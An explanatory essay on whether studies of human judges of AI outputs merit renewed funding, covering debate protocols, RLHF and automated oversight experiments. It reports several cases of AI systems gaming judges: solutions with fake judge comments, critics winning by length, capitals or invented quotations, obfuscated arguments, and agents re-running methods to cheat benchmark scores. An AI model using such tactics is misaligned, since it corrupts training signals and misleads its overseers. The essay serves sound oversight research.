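# Should research on how reliably humans judge AI get renewed funding and hiring?

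## What human-judge research studies, and why its funding is in question

Human-judge research is the experimental study of how well people assess the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers use these assessments to train their models. For example, a language model writes a piece of code, a person reads it and records whether it is good, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. But the person may not be able to tell from reading the code whether it will run. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this as an example of a model that is more capable than the people whose judgments train it. If the person approves faulty code because it looks right, training makes the model more likely to produce code that only looks right.

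### Judges and their errors

Here, a judge is a person, an AI model or a combination of both that decides whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct or acceptable. Human-judge reliability is how often, and under what conditions, human judges reach the right verdict. The best-known use of their verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. For example, a rater might see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters pick.

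Some tasks hardly need a judge, such as sums, where a program can compare the answer with an answer key. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind's oversight team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that automatic tests can't fully assess even coding, because a coding agent should write code that others can maintain as well as code that passes the tests. A person or an AI has to judge whether the code is maintainable.

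AI systems become harder to judge as they become more complex. In a 2018 talk, Askell, then working on the problem at OpenAI, imagined an AI controlling a large set of industrial robots. She said she could not tell whether the robots were doing a good job overall, but she could check whether one small action by one robot would have one small result. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let judges supervise AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. Many of these methods work as her example suggests, by reducing a hard question to easier ones that a person can answer.

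Debate is the method researchers have studied most closely with human participants. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then decide which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of a traveller choosing a holiday, with one system recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska system has no answer and loses. The traveller can judge this debate by following the exchange, without already knowing anything about passports.

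Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind study of large language models (LLMs), makes this comparison. In the version that the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the setup stands in for RLHF because the judge must decide whether to believe a single adviser that nobody contradicts.

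Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI, describes a system that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulator because that behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clip shown to human evaluators. It compares this to a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and so has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. AI judges also have weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that when they first trained a critic to persuade an AI judge, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, which they stopped with a word limit.

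A preference for length is a systematic error because it biases judgements in the same direction every time. Random errors, such as lapses of attention, vary in direction and cancel out when many judgements are pooled. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 75 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each person's accuracy to 40 per cent on some question, the majority is right only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post of May 2025, explains that an oversight protocol can overcome noise by sampling a judge's answers often enough, but to overcome systematic error it has to find different questions that the judge gets right. The protocol's designers therefore need to know something about where people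 go wrong, which human-judge research is supposed to tell them.

### How researchers measure a judge

Experimenters score a judge by the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. But scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody has the ground truth. Irving and Askell, who note that developers would train on it directly if they had it, get around this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not.

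In one common design, the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations from the story, and the judge chooses between two answers. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so any accuracy above that is what the judge gained from the exchange. Running the same questions under consultancy, where there is no opponent, shows how much of that gain came from having one.

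Good questions for debate experiments are scarce. According to Irving and Askell, each one needs a plausible false answer, debaters who know more than the judge, an argument too long for either side to write out in full, and a few facts that the judge can check. Human debaters must also not reveal a lie by their tone of voice or by taking longer to invent it, because an AI system would have no such tells. Several of these requirements conflict, and experts who know a subject well may be poor liars. Barnes and colleagues found that some questions seemed promising until somebody tried to argue for the wrong answer and discovered a reasonable case for it. In those cases, the right answer had seemed known only because the question was loosely worded.

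Judges who score well on such questions may still do badly on the questions that matter. In a post, UK AISI states the assumption formally by treating the human judge as a function *H* that returns an answer to each question *x*, and supposing that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The error rate depends on μ. People may err on 2 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet, but a debater trained to win will steer towards the questions they get wrong, where the error rate could be close to 100 per cent. A reader of the post asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when there are no ground-truth answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce a better answer to check against, but this only helps with questions that such a team can answer.

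### The 2019 call for social scientists

Irving and Askell made the founding case for this research while both were at OpenAI. They argued that many of the uncertainties about training AI on human judgement concern human reasoning, emotion and bias, and "can only be answered by experiment". One reason they gave was that debate may amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out will do better with debate than alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Debate may therefore work above some threshold of ability and do harm below it, and nobody knew which side people fall on. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition that could easily be wrong.

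In 2019 AI systems could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. One honest and one dishonest debater would argue before a human judge. This social-science experiment would require no machine learning and could start at once.

Irving and Askell had tried debate informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog while the judge saw a blank screen. The debaters could draw rectangles on the screen and, at the end, reveal one pixel each. The honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ruin the game by asking each side to spend fifteen seconds naming details, which a human liar finds hard to do quickly. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science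 before a layperson, who believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. Irving and Askell then let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge of a second debate, on quantum computing, picked the honest side. Two debates prove little, but they suggest that small changes in format matter a great deal.

The research programme that followed asked how well untrained people judge, whether tests can identify good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training or teamwork helps. Irving and Askell were encouraged by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improves forecasters for a year or more. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They also expected the work to require many judges, possibly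 thousands to tens of thousands of people giving millions of short judgements.

On 19 February 2019, the day the paper appeared, OpenAI announced in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it was hiring full-time social scientists to run such experiments. Its researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

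### What OpenAI's human debates found

A team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans ran the debates in the second half of 2019. It began by showing transcripts to workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. But even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not reliably find the right answer.

The team then set itself a stricter target, which was that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics and confuse almost everyone. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

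Barnes and colleagues describe a series of dishonest tactics, each of which still worked after the team had fixed the one before. In free-form debate, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept returning to the strongest part of a weak case. The team responded by making the debaters choose a single claim to argue about, then a claim within that one, and so on until the question was narrow enough for the judge to decide. The dishonest debater then began using ambiguous wording. It is hard to define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and a debater whose words had two possible meanings could always claim later to have meant the more convenient one.

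The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question several copies of the opponent, taken from an earlier point in the debate and unable to confer, and quote their answers to the judge. If the opponent is lying and hasn't settled every detail in advance, the copies will contradict each other. Humans can't be copied, so the experiments approximated this, for example with teams of two. The researchers thought cross-examination helped in practice, but UK AISI notes that more recent human debates have not used it and lists replication as an open problem.

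The other weakness, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, proved harder to fix. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the opponent knows it must contain a mistake but cannot say where. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe this as breaking an easy problem into many hard ones. If one step in a hundred is false and the judge has time to check five at random, the judge will miss it 95 times in 100. Theorists have since designed a form of debate that avoids some obfuscated arguments, but UK AISI's agenda still lists testing it with human participants as future work.

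The OpenAI debates were internal trials. The team deliberately gave up statistical comparison in order to change the rules quickly, so its reports show that these failures occur but not how often. Still, this is the sort of result Irving and Askell had hoped for. People arguing about ice cubes found faults in a proposed safety method before any AI system could have exposed them.

### What "renewed" support could mean

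Part of the 2019 reasoning no longer applies, because AI systems can now debate in ordinary language and people don't need to stand in for them. In experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, AI models wrote not only the solutions and critiques but also the verdicts. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers only to measure how inaccurate the AI judge was. This approach, in which an AI model rather than a person gives the individual verdicts, is called automated oversight. If it works, a funder may reasonably ask what another experiment on human judges would add.

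The answer depends on what kind of renewed support the funder has in mind. It could mean more money, chiefly grants for universities and non-profit groups that recruit and pay participants. It could mean more jobs inside AI laboratories for social scientists, who would work with unreleased models and help decide how raters do their job. It could also mean different studies for the same money. UK AISI, for instance, wants trials with people who audit the actions of AI agents. Nearly everything these auditors see on the screen is harmless and their attention drifts, and very little in the debates of 2019 applies to this task.

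Someone who doubts that academic studies finish in time to influence a fast-moving laboratory could oppose new grants and still want a psychologist on the team that writes the rating instructions. Someone who doesn't trust laboratories to publish unwelcome findings might support the grants and oppose the hire. Either could think that further debates between human debaters are a poor use of time.

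Those who see less need for such studies argue that AI judges can give far more verdicts than people, and that methods such as debate training make those judges harder to fool, so individual human raters' errors matter less and less. Supporters of renewal reply that oversight still ends in a human verdict because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes, current protocols assume that a person can judge each subtask correctly, and nobody has shown that people can.

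## The argument that automated oversight makes human-judge studies less central

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot judge AI outputs fast enough to supply the verdicts that training needs.
2. AI judges can supply those verdicts, and protocols such as debate can reduce the AI judges' errors.
3. People then design the rules and audit the results.
4. The accuracy of people as direct judges therefore matters less than it did.

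Google DeepMind's oversight team comes close to making this argument about its own work. In an August 2026 post on debate training, Kenton and colleagues say that people are too slow to judge long tasks and that people's role is to write the rules and check the results. Their experiment is evidence that debate makes an AI judge harder to fool. One could infer from these claims that studies of human judges are less central, but the post does not draw that conclusion.

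### Why people are too slow

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and each attempt needs a score, called the reward, before training can continue. Kenton and colleagues write that a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which makes fast human judgements "hopelessly impractical". A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them.

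Labels that are slow to collect also go out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels may describe how an earlier version of the model behaved.

When a program can check the result of a task, nobody needs to read the attempt. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks crisp and the others fuzzy, and they think nearly every task is at least partly fuzzy. For the fuzzy part, they think the only practical source of rewards is a language model acting as judge or a reward model trained on human feedback. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next.

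People can't judge all the text a model produces in training, but their verdicts can still set the standard that a faster judge applies. In RLHF, for example, a reward model learns to predict people's verdicts from a sample and then scores all the outputs that people never see. It can keep up with training just as an AI judge can, but it also picks up the raters' systematic errors, so if they favour long answers, it will too.

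### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an AI judge can stay reliable while a more capable model trains to get its approval. The model in training was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model that stayed unchanged. They used maths problems with known final answers, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. On its own, the judge solved about 66 per cent of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

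In each round of training, the model first plays a role called Alice, in which it reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a final answer. The same model, given different instructions, then plays a role called Bob, in which it reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample this verdict eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob gets the remainder, so a six-to-two vote for Alice gives Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both rewards are used to train the same model, so it practises solving and criticising at the same time.

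Bob's job is to make the training signal more accurate, and a developer who deploys the model keeps only Alice's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore care only about Bob's effect on Alice's solutions, and they don't mind if he lies. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whether or not the client is guilty.

The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked Alice's final answer against the answer key, which shows roughly how well the model could do if every verdict were right.

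In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while the share of problems Alice solved correctly rose, peaked at about 72.6 per cent and then fell. With Bob's critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. With the answer key, it peaked at 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and the answer key, or about 45 per cent. All of these results are from problems kept out of training.

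The two-point gain is modest, as Kenton and colleagues say. They think it matters more that accuracy held steady afterwards. On a fuzzy task, a developer training without Bob would see the reward keep rising and, with no answer key, would not know when to stop.

Alice's methods in the baseline were crude. Many solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent did. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

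The figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The 45 per cent figure is also rough, because its ceiling comes from the single run with the answer key.

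### Bob's tricks and the missing answer key

Adding an opponent creates a second way to fool the judge. The researchers set a word limit of between 50 and 150 words to keep the opponent, Bob, from winning on length. In preliminary runs without the limit, accuracy collapsed. Even with it, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that training current models by debate will lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrain the debaters.

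Kenton and colleagues reply that Bob's advantage is partly how debate is meant to work. Bob writes second and can tailor the critique to the solution, so Alice has to write a solution convincing enough to withstand any critique. But they concede that a limit tight enough to stop the shouting may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, which the judge would then miss. They suggest trying other protocols or adding rules to the judge's instructions, and name this kind of hacking as one of the main problems for their next experiments.

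A side experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies with the judge. The researchers used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Honest debaters at OpenAI had similar trouble convincing human judges in 2019.

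However, a protocol can make up for some of a judge's weakness. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When they let Alice reply to the critique, accuracy recovered almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. Other remedies failed, and showing the judge two solutions side by side, much as raters see them in RLHF, led to faster hacking than showing it one.

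All these comparisons depend on an answer key. Without it, the researchers could still have noticed Bob's takeover, since Bob was winning almost every round, but the baseline's failure would have looked like success because the reward was rising. Kenton and colleagues warn that results may be worse on fuzzy tasks, because a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one without a clear deduction to follow.

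Kenton and colleagues' next step is to extend debate to fuzzy tasks, where they suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. This test would show whether debate brings a small judge's verdicts closer to a large judge's. It would not reveal errors that both judges make, and two models from the same developer may well share many errors. Somebody would still have to check the large judge against an independent standard.

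### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues leave training aside and ask only whether a critic helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers correctly. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule for transforming a grid. The stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, then acts as the critic and agrees or disagrees with it. The weaker model, as judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition is a form of consultancy with no critic, in which the consultant argues for its own answer and never has to defend one it would reject.

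A judge's score is the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the table, Qwen models come from Alibaba and gpt-oss models from OpenAI.

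| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Right verdicts the judge worked out itself, without a critic | The same, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
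| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings, and the changes in the other two are small enough that they could be due to chance. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a correct one because it reinforces flawed reasoning.

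Elasky and colleagues find that two conditions separate the pairings. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The small gpt-oss judge mostly worked through the problem itself when it had only the consultant, but mostly stopped doing so once a critic was present.

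Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time whether or not they saw the later exchanges. A developer labelling answers could therefore get most of the gain from one critique, at lower cost. The experiment did not test what longer debates might add during training. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The first gain in the table also shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

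Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check both conditions before relying on debate. But a developer can't tell whether the critic beats the judge without knowing which answers are right. A program can be checked against test cases and a puzzle against a target grid. For a research plan or an essay, people would probably have to supply the correct labels, so the check would be only as good as their judgment. Elasky and colleagues suspect that a critic would also help on such tasks, though they have not tried it.

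### What people would still do

In the approach that Kenton and colleagues describe, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of evaluating outputs directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a study with a similar division of labour, in which AI agents do alignment research and people decide how to score it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten common faults out of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built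 on one another's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety research. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

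Anthropic cautions that this is not a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

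In Chen and colleagues' study, people and agents competed at inventing training methods but not at judging. The study bears on the argument by showing that some research can proceed without a person judging each result. In the first version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance.

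The new wording is more accurate, because people had to judge the benchmarks. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They checked that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure, rather than confusion about the task. Even if an inspection of 25 examples finds no wrong labels, up to one label in ten could still be wrong. Some of the benchmarks also use an AI judge to grade the answers.

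In a further trial that came closer to full automation, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The scores came from Petri, a tool in which AI models hold and grade the test conversations, and cover only the ten faults in the study.

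In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem in scalable oversight, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented that work as a way for alignment research to keep up with AI progress.

Models did much of the auditing too. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of 1,601 attempts by agents running on the same model and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent had re-run an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says future models might not. Estimating how much the monitor missed would need a separate check.

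People may also miss mistakes. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Models also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, and a reviewer may not think to look for it.

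Some failures would be easy to catch. An auditor who read ten solutions from the later stages of DeepMind's baseline would almost certainly have found Alice posing as the judge. How well an audit protects against errors depends on which ones people notice, and only experiments with people can measure that.

*Alignment is not solved* favours automating alignment research but accepts that research taste may become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. One remedy it proposes is to let models try many things, filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones several times. Replication would catch flukes, but a judge would still have to choose which findings are interesting, and repeating an experiment would not reveal a flaw in its design.

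### How much less central

If AI judges supply most of the verdicts in training, making human raters slightly more accurate changes the resulting model less than it would have in 2019. That is a reason to spend less on some studies, such as those of how well untrained raters choose between two short answers, but it is a weaker reason where developers still train reward models on people's choices.

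The argument could show that human-judge studies are unnecessary only if there were a way to find an AI judge's errors without relying on human verdicts at any point. In mathematics, an answer key makes this possible. No experiment described here provides an equivalent for fuzzy tasks, and Kenton and colleagues do not claim that people can leave the process, since they rely on people to audit it.

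Automated oversight changes the material that people have to judge. An auditor of debate training would read a problem, a solution, a critique and a verdict, and decide whether the AI judge had got it right. The judges in OpenAI's debates had a similar task, but they settled the question themselves, without an earlier verdict to agree with. A person who sees that a model has already approved a solution may check it less carefully, much as the small gpt-oss judge stopped working through problems once a critic was added. Human-judge research could test whether people do this and whether hiding the verdict until they have made up their own minds would prevent it, which are questions that hardly arose in 2019.

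Mistakes at this level also affect more results. A researcher who approves a faulty benchmark distorts the evaluation of every method that the agents score on it, while a rater who picks the wrong answer spoils only one comparison among thousands. Because there are far fewer such decisions, a laboratory could have several people make each one independently, but that would only help with errors they do not share.

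How much less important human-judge studies become therefore depends on how much of AI training is fuzzy. Someone who expects laboratories to turn most of what they care about into tasks with checkable answers can reasonably expect to need few such studies. Kenton and colleagues expect the opposite, which is why they want AI judges. But if nearly every task is partly fuzzy, almost none has a complete answer key for checking the AI judge.

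## The argument that human judgement remains the final ground truth

When a task has no answer key, someone has to say which verdicts are correct, and so far that has been a person. Supporters of human-judge research conclude that human judgement remains the final ground truth, however many verdicts AI models supply. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

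The claim that human judgement remains the final ground truth can mean three things. It could mean that people are the standard for facts, so an answer is correct because people judge it correct. It could mean that they are the standard for values, so an output is good because it is what people want. Or it could mean that people are the ones who have to decide whether to accept a system as safe. Someone can believe one of these claims and reject the others, and each gives a different reason to study human judges.

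### A proof, a piece of advice and a safety report

The slogan that human judgement remains the final ground truth is mostly false as a claim about facts. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid when each step follows from the ones before it, whether or not mathematicians approve it or even read it. A proof assistant, a program that applies the rules of logic to each step, can check this without a human verdict.

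People still have to decide what the proof should prove. Suppose a developer asks an AI to prove that a program sorts any list into ascending order, and the AI writes a formal theorem stating only that the output is sorted. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that theorem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, acknowledge that their own method has this limit, because checking a formal statement does not show that it matches what someone meant in ordinary language.

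Now suppose a woman asks an AI whether to take a better-paid job 300 miles from her elderly father. The AI may be wrong about rents or train times, but she can look those up. How much extra pay would make up for seeing her father less often depends on what she cares about, so it is much more plausible here that a person sets the standard.

It is less clear which of her judgements counts. She might like the advice when she reads it, regret following it a month later and be glad of it after two years. In RLHF, the judgement often comes from a paid rater who has never met her. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as not directly observable, dependent on context and liable to change, and they treat what human feedback measures as an open question.

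A developer can't settle how an AI should behave by asking how a human adviser would behave, because people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike, as shown by studies that Chen and Xie (2026) cite in *The Alignment Target Problem*. Writing the values down as rules for an AI judge to apply doesn't solve the problem either. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), preference data and written principles move the problem into the specification, which may itself miss what people intended.

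A safety report involves both facts and values. Suppose a laboratory estimates a 1 per cent chance that its next model is scheming. No vote can change whether the model is scheming, but deciding whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on values, and people outside the laboratory have a stake in that decision. Someone also has to approve the release and answer for the consequences. An AI judge can recommend release, but nobody can dismiss it or take it to court if the recommendation turns out badly.

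People have the final say on whether to accept an AI system, but that doesn't make their judgements accurate. A hospital director who approves a new scanner is responsible for it but can't check the physics, so they mainly need to know whose checks to trust. The equivalent question for studies of people who approve AI systems is how well they can tell a sound safety report from a misleading one.

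### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at UK AISI make the case for studying these judgements. They argue that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training. People select the data, state the preferences that models learn from, audit the finished systems and monitor them while they work. Yet researchers have hardly examined the psychology of these judgements. They also observe that delegating work to other people is tolerably safe because of norms and institutions that AI agents are not subject to.

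Voudouris and colleagues want research on five bottlenecks, which one can illustrate as follows:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: a rater prefers an answer because a much worse one appeared beside it.
- Plural and contested values: two careful raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone to write an angry letter to an employer, and neither has made a mistake.
- Limited attention and throughput: an auditor who has read 200 harmless records skims the next one.
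- Limited counterfactual reasoning: a reviewer sees that an agent behaved well but can't easily work out what it would have done if nobody had been watching.
- Expertise-limited verification: a rater with no medical training has to decide which of two treatment plans is safer.

AI judges would relieve some of these bottlenecks more than others. They clearly help with throughput, which is why Google DeepMind's team says it uses them. A critic that knows more than the rater might help with expertise, and developers can rerun an agent under different conditions instead of imagining what it would do. But an AI judge cannot settle whose values to apply, and one trained on people's verdicts may copy their biases.

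UK AISI also lists reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways people can corrupt a training signal. Psychologists have studied many such distortions for decades, but according to the workshop proposal, they have rarely applied that work to evaluating open-ended text, which is what raters of AI systems do.

People still catch some errors that models miss. On 12.7 per cent of 3,957 items in Shi and colleagues' tests, small committees of human raters were right and the AI was wrong. But the researchers could count those items only because experts or answer keys had already supplied the correct answers, so the raters' judgement was not the ground truth in this study.

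### A procedure that consults a person

UK AISI's 2025 model of debate states what researchers would have to assume about people before relying on their verdicts. *H* again stands for the human judge, whose answer to a question may differ from one day to the next. *M* is a procedure that breaks a large question into smaller ones and consults *H* on them. The developer wants to show that *M*(*H*), the procedure used with real people who make mistakes, is safe.

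Suppose the large question is whether a long literature review is accurate. *M* might divide the review into ten sections of ten paragraphs, with ten claims in each paragraph, and ask *H* whether each claim matches its source. That makes 1,000 questions, too many for one person. In a debate, one debater defends the review while the other picks out a section, then a paragraph, then a claim, so *H* answers only one question.

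The shortcut works if *H* is right about that one question. If people systematically misjudge 20 of the 1,000 claims, a dishonest debater needs to find only one of them.

The model therefore needs an assumption about where *H* errs. Researchers may already know some errors, such as a tendency to misread double negatives, and can design *M* to avoid them. For the rest, the model uses an upper limit, ε, on the share of questions that *H* gets wrong, and assumes that nobody knows which questions those are. Research on human judges could help estimate ε and find errors that designers can then work around.

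UK AISI suggests guarding against unknown errors in human judgement by letting one debater overrule the human. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may select up to a fraction ε of the possible questions and dictate the human's answers to them. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many human mistakes. She would do better with a claim that several sources support independently than with one that depends on a single source.

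If ε is lower than people's real error rate, Bob can't overrule all their mistakes, but if it is too high, he can defeat true statements. A reader of the post also objected that if Bob selects the questions after hearing the main one, even a tiny fraction of all possible questions might include every relevant one, and Alice would lose whether or not she was right.

One participant in the discussion suggested, without enthusiasm, raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it slightly. This would base the safety margin on how much lost progress a developer can tolerate instead of on how often people err.

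Researchers could estimate ε for the questions that matter for safety by sampling the questions that trained debaters put to people in debates and measuring how often ordinary judges disagree with a larger team of experts. The estimate would be only as accurate as the experts' answers.

### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

Suppose 51 people judge a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 26 of them are. The chance that exactly *k* judges are right is C(51, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(51 − *k*), where C(51, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 51. Adding these chances from *k* = 26 to *k* = 51 gives the chance that the majority is right, shown in the last column of the table.

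| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 51 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 7% |

A test might well contain both kinds of question. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time on 90 questions and 40 per cent of the time on another ten. Panels of 51 would get about 91 of the 100 right, which looks excellent. But nearly all their mistakes would be on the ten hard questions, the kind a trained debater would seek out.

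Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can't tell from the votes whether judges tend to get it right. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a panel of 51 splits about 36 to 15 for the correct answer, but if each is right only 30 per cent of the time, the panel favours the wrong answer by the same margin. Researchers can tell these cases apart by giving people questions with known answers, which is a good reason to run such tests before relying on panels.

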